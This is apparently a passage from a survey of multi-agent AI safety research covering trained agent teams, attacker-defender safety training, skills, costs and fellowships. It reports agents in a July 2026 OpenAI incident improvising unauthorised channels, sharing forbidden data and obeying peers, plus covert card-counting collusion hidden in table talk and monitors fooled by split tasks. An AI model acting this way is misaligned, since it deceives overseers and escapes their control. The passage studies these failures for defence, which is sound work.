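Training raised the pair's results by about 19 points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval compared with untrained agents working in parallel. Letting the untrained agents discuss their code barely changed their results. It is less clear whether a trained pair is better than one larger model. The comparison in the last row favors the pair, because its agents received error reports from other tools and could revise their code. With a single attempt, the pair did worse than the trained larger model on HumanEval but better on the problems chosen for being divisible.

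The agents found several ways to divide the work. Often the helper solved the main problem and the main function added a backup in case the helper was wrong. Nobody had specified this arrangement, but it makes sense when an agent can't see its partner's code.

In one writing experiment, two 1.7-billion-parameter models learned to write a short and a long summary of the same post. They scored 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for one untrained model of similar total size. The reward was based on the lengths of the two summaries, the words they shared and their use of transition words. The scores therefore show that the pair learned to satisfy these measures together, but they are weak evidence that a reader would prefer the summaries.

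Studies of teams like these address miscoordination but offer little evidence about conflict, since the agents never have different interests. Training on a shared reward could even create a weakness if the agents later meet agents outside their team, as it did for the cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

### Attackers and defenders

The other simple case is a game between two players with completely opposed interests. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) describes using such a game to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Developers usually look for prompts that make a finished model produce harmful output, then train the model on them. An attacker trained against a fixed model tends to find a few successful attacks and repeat them. Jaques and colleagues instead train the attacker and defender together, so that an attack stops working once the defender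 learns to handle it, and the attacker has to find another.

One model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions, and reasons privately in each role. A *reward model*, a model trained to score outputs, judges the defender's response. The defender loses if it produces something harmful or refuses a harmless request, so it cannot win by refusing everything. The resulting model produced up to 95% fewer harmful outputs than models with ordinary safety training on a range of benchmarks, while refusals rose by only 5%.

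Jaques also argues on theoretical grounds that at the game's equilibrium, the defender responds safely to any prompt the attacker can pose. If some prompt still produced a harmful response, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Training has to reach the equilibrium. The existence of an equilibrium doesn't ensure this, because learners can cycle or stop improving before they find it.
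- The attacker has to be able to produce every prompt that matters. A prompt outside its range could still succeed.
- The reward model has to be right, because "safe" in the game means that the reward model scored the response as safe.
- A safe response has to exist for every prompt, and the defender has to be able to give it.

Cutting harmful outputs by 95% still leaves some, so at least one of these assumptions failed in practice. The reduction is valuable even without the guarantee, but it was measured on particular benchmarks and does not prove safety.

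The method relies on the special properties of two-player zero-sum games, which Dafoe and colleagues thought AI research had overemphasised. These games suit this problem because an attacker wants the opposite of what the defender wants. Most ordinary users, however, share many of the model's goals, so the equilibrium guarantee would not cover their interactions even if all its assumptions held. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jaques argues more broadly that safety training is wrong to treat users as a static environment, because they adapt to the model.

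### Training models to manage and obey one another

The largest AI companies have a practical reason to train agents together, because a complex job takes less time if one agent, the *orchestrator*, can divide it among *subagents*. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that it trains its frontier models to do this. A model can launch a small number of subagents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. According to OpenAI's shorter account, only a fraction of training samples enable these features, and in most settings agents are supposed to work alone.

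The technical report also describes how unauthorised communication developed during training. An agent would leave a note in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid. Other agents sometimes found the note, inferred that they were not alone and began using the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

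OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training with the official tool, where collaboration is beneficial. The rise in serious cases is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of training started it. The security news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the main model in the incident for persistence as well as collaboration. A very persistent agent with an impossible task might look for help even if it had never worked with a subagent. OpenAI could separate these causes by training two models that differ only in whether they train with the collaboration tool, and comparing how often each improvises a channel.

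Such training may also make agents too deferential. A subagent should normally follow its orchestrator, but an agent that learns to follow other agents' requests may also obey agents that have no authority over it. Wijk and colleagues say that agents in the incident may have taken their peers' requests as instructions. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in this deference. OpenAI's own accounts link the training only to unauthorised communication, and list the adoption of other agents' goals as a separate problem. The link between subagent training and deference is therefore plausible but unproven.

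The cooperators that Piche and colleagues trained had met only partners with the same goal, so their training never taught them to resist anyone else. Subagents may have a similar gap in their training, which OpenAI is working to fill. It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it also plans to make agents robust to messages from unverified channels.

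Too much distrust is also a problem, because an agent that ignores legitimate corrections is harder to control. A useful test would therefore be to send the same request through an authorised and an unauthorised channel and compare how often the agent complies.

How widely these concerns apply depends on how other companies train their models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, and points out that confirming this would help show whether unsanctioned coordination comes from subagent training or from reinforcement learning more generally. A more general cause would be more worrying, because companies could not remove it by changing one type of task. Anderson also warns that limits on message length may push subagents towards terse communication that people find hard to monitor.

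### Which earlier results carry over

Non-stationarity carries over almost unchanged to language models. The slope of −(1 + q) comes from the payoffs and doesn't depend on whether the player is a small network or a language model. Piche and colleagues confirmed experimentally that language models drift in the same direction. Liu and colleagues note that agents learning independently are not guaranteed to settle on a good joint policy.

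Credit assignment also remains a problem, but the standard solutions are harder to transfer. Earlier MARL often trained an additional network, a *central critic*, which took every agent's observations and actions as input and estimated their value. This is difficult with language models because the number of possible messages is enormous. Averaging over repeated attempts removes the need for a critic, but Liu and colleagues have shown this to work only for two small models on short tasks. A project that takes many agents several days would provide few complete attempts to compare, and each agent's contribution would be harder to detect in the final result.

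Opponent shaping has worked with language models in two-player games with known payoffs. It has not been tested on the most capable models, in large groups, or between agents from companies that do not share their rewards. It can also be harmful, as in work by Segura and colleagues, cited by Piche and colleagues, in which language-model agents learned to steer opponents into positions where they could be exploited. A developer who wants agents that reciprocate would therefore have to check how the agents influence their partners' behavior as well as how much reward they receive.

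## How the skills the work needs have changed

Experiments on language-model agents require less skill in training neural networks than the earlier reinforcement learning work did, and more skill in designing behavioural experiments. Game theory is as useful as before, and reinforcement learning is becoming more useful again now that researchers have begun to train language models together. The best evidence for this is the skills people needed to run the studies. Job advertisements and fellowship calls are weaker evidence, because they list what an employer hopes for and few of them concern multi-agent safety.

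### One question, two projects

To test whether a group of agents will exhaust a shared resource, a researcher could train small networks, as in the 2017 apple-harvesting experiment, or use language models, as in GovSim's simulated lake.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Build the world | Program a grid and a regrowth rule that run fast enough for millions of steps | Describe the setting in words and program only the fish count |
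| Set the goal | Write a reward, such as one point per apple | Write an instruction, which competes with tendencies from earlier training |
| Obtain agents that can play | Train networks and tune the learning rate, exploration and network size | Get access to models and write a scaffold with memory and rules for reading replies |
| Repeat the experiment | Train again from a new *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices | Run again, and vary the wording of the prompt |
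| Measure the result | Calculate harvests and inequality from the logs | Do the same, and code the transcripts for promises, threats and misunderstandings |
| Find the cause | Disable the beam or change the map | Remove the conversation, swap one agent or add a control prompt |

Both versions require the researcher to tell restraint from incompetence. A researcher who had stopped training in the apple game before the agents learned to harvest well would have reported a sustainable society. With language models, incompetence can instead look like a lack of restraint, since GovSim's agents often emptied the lake because they could not work out a safe catch. The remedy in the apple game is to train for longer and watch the learning curve, whereas in GovSim it is to question each agent separately about the arithmetic, which is closer to how a psychologist works.

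### What the language-model version would cost

As an illustration, take 5 models, 4 wordings of the scenario, 50 runs of each combination and 200 calls to a model per run:

5 × 4 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 calls

Two hundred calls is a reasonable figure for five agents over 12 months. If each agent needs three calls a month, to choose its catch, talk and update its notes, that makes 180, which leaves 20 for replies the software cannot read.

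If a model call reads 3,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes 300 at $10 per million, it costs 0.9 cents, and the experiment costs $1,800. If the models reason at length and write 3,000 tokens per call, the total is $7,200. These prices are assumptions, and real ones vary widely between models. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, offered $12,000 for computing in summer 2026 on top of a $15,000 stipend. The experiment fits that allowance if a call costs no more than 6 cents on average.

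Proper controls can use up the allowance quickly. In GovSim, for example, separating the effect of asking "What if everybody does that?" from the effect of stating the sustainable amount takes four versions of the prompt, containing the question, the amount, both or neither. That raises the total to 800,000 calls, which cost $28,800 with the longer replies. Coding the transcripts also takes time. Two people who each code 100 transcripts at 15 minutes apiece need 50 hours in total.

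A reinforcement-learning version might compare 4 regrowth rules, with 10 seeds per rule and 3,000 training episodes per seed. If 12 agents each acted 1,000 times per episode, they would make 1.44 billion decisions in total. The networks are so small that each decision takes almost no compute, and the main expenses are total computing time and the engineering that makes the simulator fast.

Both projects yield less evidence than these totals suggest. Each run gives one outcome, whether the lake collapses or survives, so the 200,000 calls produce 1,000 outcomes. Agents that train together are not independent, so their 1.44 billion decisions amount to 40 separate results.

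### Skills that matter less

The 2024 Concordia Contest is the clearest case of a study that did not require skill in training agents, because entrants submitted only a scaffold. They did not need to choose a learning rate or stabilise the training of twelve small networks, though those skills still matter wherever researchers train the agents themselves. Smith and colleagues write that early work on cooperative agents concentrated on what emerges when agents learn from scratch, and that language models shifted the field's interest to agents that can cooperate in human settings.

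### Skills that matter more

*Agent software* replaces much of the work on networks. According to Smith and colleagues, a scaffold can keep a lasting memory, do calculations, enforce logical constraints and simplify complicated observations before the model reads them. Larger experiments need more than a scaffold. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for environments with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and communication channels in *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, part of its 2026 funding call. It would also fund shared ways of logging what many agents do, and methods that use data from real deployments to check whether a simulation's conclusions hold outside it.

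*Behavioural experiment design* matters because a researcher cannot read a language model's goal off a reward function. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of an agent that may follow a norm only to avoid the consequences of breaking it, or may follow it regardless. To find out which, a researcher needs an experiment in which breaking the norm has no consequences and the agent has reason to believe this. An agent may also show a property in one group and not in another, so the researcher has to vary the other agents in the group as well as the agent's instructions.

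Causal controls matter because the text telling an agent that it is in a group can by itself change the agent's behaviour, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed.

*Hierarchical statistics* are methods for data that fall into groups, such as runs that share a wording. In the lake experiment, the standard error (SE) of one model's collapse rate is roughly

SE² = s²/W + v/N

Here W is the number of wordings, N is the total number of runs, s is the standard deviation of the collapse rate across wordings, and v is the variance of a single run's outcome, which is at most 0.25. Suppose s is 20 percentage points and v is 0.25. The design above, with 4 wordings and 200 runs per model, then has a standard error of 10.6 points. Using 20 wordings with 10 runs each takes the same number of calls and cuts the error to 5.7 points. A researcher who treated all 200 runs as independent would report an error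 of 3.5 points for both designs, which is far too low for the first.

Allowing for differences between scenarios can change a study's conclusions. When Smith and colleagues did this for the Concordia Contest, far fewer entries clearly beat the baseline.

*Security* barely mattered in older experiments such as the apple game, whose agents could not affect anything outside it. The OpenAI and UK incidents of July 2026 showed that agents that operate computers can affect the outside world. The funders therefore want testbeds where researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without the risk that it escapes. Researchers also need to know how attackers think. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent's record separately failed against an attacker who split a harmful task among several agents. Someone used to testing one model at a time could easily build a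 monitor with that flaw.

### Skills that kept their value

Game theory still determines what an experiment can show. Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is hard to interpret unless the experimenter has worked out when cooperating benefits a player, and small errors in the payoffs can spoil the test. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments with LLMs*, a description of a 2026–27 student project by Forrest, Maley and Jones, provides an example in its introductory story. Two prisoners get 5 years each if both stay silent and 8 each if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets 10.

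These numbers make a proper dilemma for a single round. In a repeated game, however, two prisoners who take turns testifying average (0 + 10)/2 = 5 years, the same as if they always stayed silent. The usual condition for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 2R > T + S, fails because 2 × (−5) equals 0 + (−10). If a tournament used these prison sentences as payoffs, two models that took turns testifying would appear to cooperate only half the time, while doing as well as a pair that always stayed silent. The project may well use other payoffs, but noticing the problem takes some game theory.

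Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested players to good outcomes, also remains useful. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a 2025 study by Li and Shirado that found that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, so better reasoning may not reduce the need for such rules. *CoopEval* got large improvements from contracts and mediators without changing the models. Part of the 2026 funding call described in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) is for stress-testing the protocols that let agents establish identity, build a reputation and make commitments.

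Some theory has carried over from one period to the next almost unchanged. On MATS's 2024 page *Cooperative AI*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk offers to supervise work on *safe Pareto improvements*. These arrangements let agents that would otherwise have fought settle on a more cooperative outcome without changing their relative bargaining power, so an agent that adopts one does not become easier to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation held a seminar on the same subject in March 2026.

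Testing agents with unfamiliar partners also remains necessary, since a single different member can change how a group does.

### What employers and mentors ask for

In 2025 and 2026, five job advertisements and the calls for applications from four fellowship programmes gave some evidence about these skills. The sample is very small and has no matching set from before 2023, so it can show what organisations want now but not how that has changed.

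The advertisement closest to the subject is Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Multi Agent Learning, DeepMind* (2026), posted in June for a job in London. Applicants must have five years of experience with Python or C++ and know a deep-learning framework such as JAX or PyTorch. Google DeepMind prefers, but does not require, experience with language models, such as designing harnesses or fine-tuning. It also prefers a strong background in MARL, algorithmic game theory or computational economics. The engineer will help create new multi-agent learning algorithms and run simulations on large clusters of Google's own AI chips. The advertisement is good evidence that a leading company still values expertise in MARL and game theory, although the job is not specifically about safety.

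Google DeepMind's job advert for *Research Scientist Autonomous Agents*, which closed in March 2026, mixes skills from the two periods even more. It lists fine-tuning language models, self-play, multi-agent systems and multi-turn reinforcement learning as advantages. Safety is again only one of several topics in which applicants might be interested.

Only one of the five jobs is clearly about multi-agent safety. CARMA, an AI safety organisation, advertised for a *Research Engineer* to build platforms that shape how agents interact. The job requires expertise in agent-based systems and in optimising for several objectives at once. A copy of the advertisement posted by Future of Life Organizations also lists Python, Java and familiarity with alignment or control techniques. The duties include designing ways to resolve conflicts among agents and combine their preferences, which are long-standing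 problems in economics and older multi-agent research.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a job for someone who understands network security and has built agents that call tools. It also asked for experience of connecting to language models through an API, the interface through which programs use them. Because the job is in cybersecurity, the advertisement is weak evidence of the skills that multi-agent safety work needs. Britain's AI Security Institute also advertised a position in early 2026, titled *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*.

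Fellowships specify much less. Applicants to Anthropic's 2026 programme need fluent Python, strong analytical and communication skills and four free months, and suitable backgrounds include economics and the social sciences, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation opened its first PhD fellowship to doctoral students with a specific interest in cooperation problems involving AI. For the 2026 round, the foundation judged applicants on their research proposal, experience and existing skills, according to Granted AI. In a call published by the University of Cape Town, potential counts for more than an applicant's current position.

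MATS is the only programme with an earlier page to compare. In 2024, DiGiovanni required some mathematics and game theory, clear technical writing and the ability to make progress on confusing problems, but not programming. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors from Anthropic offer empirical projects on language models, in areas that include AI control and security. The contrast fits a move from theory to experiment, but these are different mentors with different interests, and MATS still has a theory track. The summer 2025 projects it lists are also varied, and include one on negotiation between language models, one on whether teams of coding agents produce less ethical solutions than single agents, and one on errors in specifying rewards for reinforcement learning.

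In *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, David Norman, the Cooperative AI Foundation's managing director, calls for more people with a strong computer science background and a grounding in game theory, as well as researchers from the social sciences and complex systems science. According to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), one fellow will study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a testbed containing decoy agents that probe for collusion. The first project requires interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which neither version of the lake experiment needs.

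### Cheap experiments, automated coding and the return of training

Some of this change may be less of an advance than it looks. The student project on the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a willingness to read papers and enough programming to query a model through an API, while knowledge of game theory is optional. Those requirements are sensible for students, who will learn experiment design as they go, and the project's main aim of replicating earlier findings is valuable. But the same low barrier lets anyone produce a result about "cooperation" in an afternoon with one prompt and one model. In the first reinforcement-learning experiments, nobody could publish a result without building a world and getting agents to learn in it. Losing that crude filter is only partly bad, because it selected for engineering skill and persistence rather than for good questions.

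AI systems now also write much of the code for research, which weakens the case that software skills have become more important. This applies to both reinforcement learning and language-model experiments, since a coding agent can write a grid world and a training loop as well as a scaffold. If all this code becomes easy to produce, the scarcer skill is noticing when a program runs without error but measures the wrong thing. The analysis also still needs human judgement, as Wijk and colleagues found when they used AI agents to study the OpenAI transcripts. Employers still require programming, but their advertisements may lag behind practice. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a test explicitly allows it.

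Training provides the strongest reason to doubt that reinforcement learning skills have simply become less important. Piche and colleagues needed to know how to run ordinary reinforcement learning to show that it makes language models greedy, and their remedy came directly from work on opponent shaping. Anderson expects AI companies to train agents together more often and in more complex ways, and notes that adding another language model as a monitor will not solve the problem while bad behaviour still earns high reward. To see why, researchers need to understand what training reinforces.

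The Cooperative AI Foundation has kept teaching these subjects. Its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* describes a talk on Policy-Space Response Oracles, a MARL method that builds up a population of strategies by repeatedly adding good responses to the existing ones.

MARL expertise is becoming useful again, but only part of it carries over to language-model agents. Experience with networks of 32 units per layer does not teach anyone to fine-tune a model with billions of parameters across many chips, which is why Google DeepMind lists large-scale training separately from MARL. An understanding of problems such as non-stationarity and credit assignment does transfer. A researcher with that knowledge and a modest budget can work on small open models, as Piche and colleagues did. Testing whether a company's own training taught its agents to improvise secret channels requires access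 to that training as well as skill.

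## Who entered the field and by what routes

Nobody has published a census of the people who work on multi-agent safety. The best substitutes are author lists, contest entries and the intakes of training programmes. These suggest that the field, once centred on reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind, has spread to universities, non-profits and students, and that some of its leading researchers have taken up language models.

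### Two author lists, five years apart

The table groups Dafoe and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 agenda, and Hammond and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 report, by the first institution each person listed.

| Type of institution | 2020 agenda | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 1 | 26 |
| AI company | 7 | 7 |
| Non-profit | 0 | 7 |
| Independent or start-up | 0 | 4 |
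| **Total** | **8** | **44** |

The number of authors from AI companies stayed at 7, while the number from everywhere else rose from 1 to 37. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson are the only people on both lists. Larson had posts at both DeepMind and the University of Waterloo each time, but she listed DeepMind first in 2020 and Waterloo first in 2025, so the table wrongly shows her moving from a company to a university.

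The comparison exaggerates how far the field spread, because the two documents had different purposes. A small team, almost all from one company, wrote the 2020 agenda for a workshop. The 2025 report was the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, and the foundation recruited contributors widely. Both lists leave out company staff who do this work without publishing it, and the later one probably favours people the foundation already knew.

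An author list shows how many people a subject has reached, not how many work on it full time. The 2025 report had one lead author, 6 organisers, 12 major contributors, 12 minor contributors and 13 advisers. Some minor contributors supplied a single case study, and the advisers gave guidance on particular sections. These two groups made up 25 of the 44 authors, and their roles could have taken little of their time.

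Five of the seven people who led or organised the report did most of their work on it at non-profits: the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Apart Research. One of the five, Akbir Khan, had moved to Anthropic by the time the report was published.

Three researchers without senior posts contributed the report's new experiments. Sumeet Motwani, then at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed the test of drivers with incompatible rules. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Alexander Meinke, then independent researchers, contributed the other two. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, which people outside large laboratories could afford. By publication, Motwani had moved to Oxford, Feuillade-Montixi to a start-up, and Meinke to Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models.

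### What the contest entries add

The 2024 Concordia Contest was open to anyone who could write a scaffold, so its entrants should represent newcomers to the field better than an invited list of authors would. Smith and colleagues name 68 of the 197 participants for notable contributions, but only a few have backgrounds that can be confirmed from other records.

Several of these entrants had already worked on cooperation between agents. Yali Du co-wrote a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning with Leibo in 2023. Du and Shuqing Shi, another entrant, later helped build SocialJax, the faster set of reinforcement-learning games. Emanuel Tewolde, who later led *CoopEval*, studies game theory and reinforcement learning at Carnegie Mellon.

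Two others later got places on training programmes. Chacon-Chamorro (2025), in *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, describes attending the foundation's summer school in England, and Akash Kundu won a place on a research fellowship in Cape Town in 2026. These cases show that researchers trained in MARL entered a language-model contest and some entrants stayed in the field. They are weak evidence about the typical entrant, because people who publish or join programmes are the easiest to trace.

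### Three researchers who moved with the field

Joel Z. Leibo began outside multi-agent research. His page on dblp, a public index of computer-science papers, lists work on face recognition and memory in 2016. The two social-dilemma experiments followed in 2017 and Melting Pot in 2021. His first listed paper with language models in its title dates from 2023, the same year as Concordia.

Leibo kept working on reinforcement learning. The index lists five of his preprints from the first months of 2025. Two are about language models, including one on whether systems of language-model agents will cooperate, and another, SocialJax, is about reinforcement learning. At least one colleague, Ryan Faulkner, also took up language models. He wrote two papers on reinforcement learning with Leibo in 2019, and his home page now describes work on language models and social learning in the Concordia group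 that Leibo leads at Google DeepMind.

Christian Schroeder de Witt earned degrees in physics and computer science before working on deep multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The TU Delft page *Christian A. Schroeder de Witt* lists one of the resulting methods, FACMAC, which trains cooperating agents with a central critic. He then turned to hard-to-detect threats, especially *steganography*, which hides a message inside innocent-looking content. According to the University of Oxford page *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, he now runs a laboratory for multi-agent security and has raised more than £3.5 million as its sole principal investigator. The laboratory still uses MARL, alongside cryptography, game theory and interpretability.

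One of its projects, the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (September 2026), shows how far this work has moved from training agents. In it, two language-model agents play blackjack. One counts cards and tells the other when to raise its bets, using a code that they agree on before each game and hide in ordinary table talk. To recognise collusion, the researchers train *probes*, simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. They then combine the readings across the group, for instance by checking whether some agents' readings differ from the rest.

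Although the team trained the probes on a very different kind of interaction, the best method for each of four families of open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on blackjack. A score of 1 means that every colluding game ranks above every honest one, and 0.5 is chance. A language model that read only the table talk could not tell colluding games from honest ones, and when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusion. The probes were less reliable in other scenarios, including committee votes and sabotaged code reviews.

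Natasha Jaques studied both psychology and computer science, according to the University of Washington's *Natasha Jaques*. Her best-known early work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, written with Leibo, Hughes and others, rewarded agents for influencing other agents' actions. She had also worked on language models before the field shifted to them. Her doctoral research, finished in 2019, developed foundational techniques for training them on human feedback, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Natasha Jaques*.

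Jaques's group shifted its emphasis to language models later than the field did. She founded the Social RL Lab at the University of Washington in 2024. Judging by their titles, about 4 of the 11 papers the lab lists for 2025 concern language models, and 4 others concern MARL. For 2026, at least 10 of 14 concern language models, and one of these presents the method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

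Leibo, Schroeder de Witt and Jaques each brought a question from their earlier work to language-model agents. Leibo kept studying how agents treat strangers, Schroeder de Witt how they communicate, and Jaques how they adapt to one another. But all three are successful researchers with institutional support, so the number of MARL specialists who tried to move and failed, or left for other subjects, cannot be inferred from their careers.

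### Where the newcomers came from

Language-model researchers are the easiest group to identify. Zhijing Jin, whose group worked on GovSim, studies causal reasoning in language models and the safety of systems that contain several of them. At the University of Toronto, Jin now supervises the doctorate of Faulkner, an engineer with a decade of experience at DeepMind. Two of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 PhD fellows are Matīss Apinis, who develops tests of how language models reason about strategic choices, and Aashiq Muhamed, who looks for the internal mechanisms behind collusion.

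*Economists and behavioural scientists* worked in the field before language models arrived. Economists, for example, ran the Q-learning experiments on pricing. Language models made their methods more useful, since researchers can now run much the same experiments on agents as on people. Economists and behavioural scientists are still a minority in the training programmes. Of the 14 fellows for 2026, only three say they are doing a doctorate outside computer science or machine learning, and only one of those, Dhara Yu, is in a behavioural science. Yu studies how people and AI systems develop social norms.

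Most of the documented security researchers trained in another field first. Schroeder de Witt came from multi-agent reinforcement learning. Julia Karbing, one of the first PhD fellows, studied economics and philosophy before starting a doctorate in multi-agent security and deception. Chandler Smith was an engineer on global health projects, then joined MATS and became a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Smith's Foresight Institute page now lists a doctorate at Oxford and a student research post at Google DeepMind. Professional security staff may be more common than these examples suggest, because they have less reason to publish papers or apply for fellowships.

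*Company test teams and government bodies* are known mainly through their reports. Anthropic has run its own experiments on groups of agents, and the Australian government commissioned a study of their risks. Government interest began before those publications, as the organisers of the 2025 report held preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of what became the UK AI Security Institute. None of these bodies says how many of its staff work on interactions between agents.

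People also move from cooperative AI into organisations that test or control AI systems. Khan moved to Anthropic, and Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist who was at Carnegie Mellon in 2025, spoke for Redwood Research at the 2026 summer school. If such moves are common, some of the field's growth will not appear in academic records.

### Courses, fellowships and grants in 2026

Newcomers can start with the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, an eight-week online course that takes 36 to 44 hours in total. It includes a weekly discussion group and covers game theory, large systems of agents and ways the research could backfire. Participants are expected to have little prior knowledge but should be comfortable reading academic papers. Past participants include a software engineer, a freelance journalist and a doctoral student in economics.

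The Cooperative AI Foundation's summer school used to serve a similar purpose. The foundation's *Events* page describes earlier versions as giving students and early-career professionals a firm grounding in the field. *Summer School 2026* describes an advanced programme for people already working in or studying cooperative AI. Applicants had to submit something they had written in the past two years, such as a paper, a research proposal or a substantial blog post. The foundation directed people without one to the course, whose strongest graduates could receive a direct invitation to apply. The school also shrank from more than 65 participants in 2025 to 45 in 2026.

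| Route | What it offers | Latest intake | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online course | Eight weeks, part-time | Not published | Not published |
| Summer school | Five days of talks and projects | 45 | Not published |
| PhD fellowship | Research budgets and access to events | 14 | 6% (14 of 240) |
| Cape Town fellowship | Three months of mentored research | 10 | About 1% |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship has become harder to win. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 16 fellows from 177 applications, an acceptance rate of 9%. A year later, the foundation had more applications and fewer places. Fellows receive money for computing and conferences, and the top 1% of applicants can also get up to $40,000 a year for living costs. Applications for 2027 close on 20 December 2026.

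The Cape Town fellowship ran from January to April 2026. Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* reports more than 1,000 applicants and a cost of about $20,500 per fellow. The organisers chose Cape Town partly because it is cheaper than Britain or the United States and partly to help researchers who face visa restrictions in those countries. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the ten fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, India and Brazil. One built a test of whether agents share private information at appropriate times. Two others built a tool in which agents represent people in a debate.

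Other routes are less specific to the subject. The foundation has worked with MATS and PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, to support people early in their careers. In 2026 it also opened an early-career grant track worth up to £100,000 according to Granted AI. Hackathons require the smallest commitment. The foundation and Apart Research ran one on multi-agent safety in 2023, which produced some of the case studies in the 2025 report.

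These intakes cannot be added together to estimate how many people have entered the field, because some people appear in more than one. Three of the four members of the team that won best project at the 2026 summer school were current or former PhD fellows. Claude Formanek was a PhD fellow in 2025, managed research at the Cape Town fellowship, gave a foundation seminar in May 2026 and won the summer school's poster prize in August.

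This overlap is evidence that people who enter the programmes tend to stay in the field. It is weaker evidence that the programmes are the reason, because a programme that accepts one applicant in a hundred will have impressive alumni even if its teaching has no effect. None of the organisers has published a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Who may have been left out

*MARL specialists* have some reason to feel unwelcome now that large funders expect work on frontier models. Fewer of the fellows' own profiles now mention reinforcement learning. Eight of the 16 fellows for 2025 mention it, compared with three of the 14 for 2026, one of them only in connection with training language models on human feedback. With so few people, the drop could be chance. If the 11 profiles that mention it were split at random between the two years, 2026 would have three or fewer about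 11% of the time. The drop could also reflect who applied, not only who was chosen.

Formanek's career shows that researchers can still enter the field through reinforcement learning. His field is offline multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from stored data without further interaction, and the poster that won the Cooperative AI Foundation's prize was on that subject.

The researchers who came from the older multi-agent field are mostly senior theorists. Vincent Conitzer, Kate Larson and Michael Wellman contributed to the 2025 report and taught at that year's summer school. The Cooperative AI Foundation also advertised the school on a long-running mailing list for agent research (*Cooperative AI Summer School*, 2025). People who built the older agent software are harder to find. They have the expertise that La Malfa and colleagues accuse language-model researchers of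 ignoring, but the programmes recruit mainly students and people early in their careers.

Groups with little money face a more concrete barrier, the price of model calls. The Cape Town budget allotted 2% to computing, about $410 per fellow. At the 0.9 cents per call assumed for the simulated-lake experiment, that would pay for roughly 45,000 of the 200,000 calls the experiment needs. The cloud company Lambda also donated time on graphics processors, which helps with open models but does not pay for calls to commercial ones.

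Even a well-funded university group has to design around such limits. Aaron Rose, the Oxford undergraduate who led the collusion project, says limited computing power was one reason the team built its own benchmark. The PhD fellowship helps a little by offering early access to the latest models where available (*PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*).

The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa observes that much AI safety research remains concentrated in a few American and European institutions. The 2025 report has 44 authors, who list 29 institutions besides the foundation that published it. Only one of these, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is clearly outside Europe and North America.

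Even with more funding, outsiders would not have the same access as company staff. The Oxford probes require access to a model's internal activity, which developers can read for their own models but do not normally provide to customers. Outside groups can therefore use the probes on open models, but not to check whether agents built on the leading commercial models are colluding.
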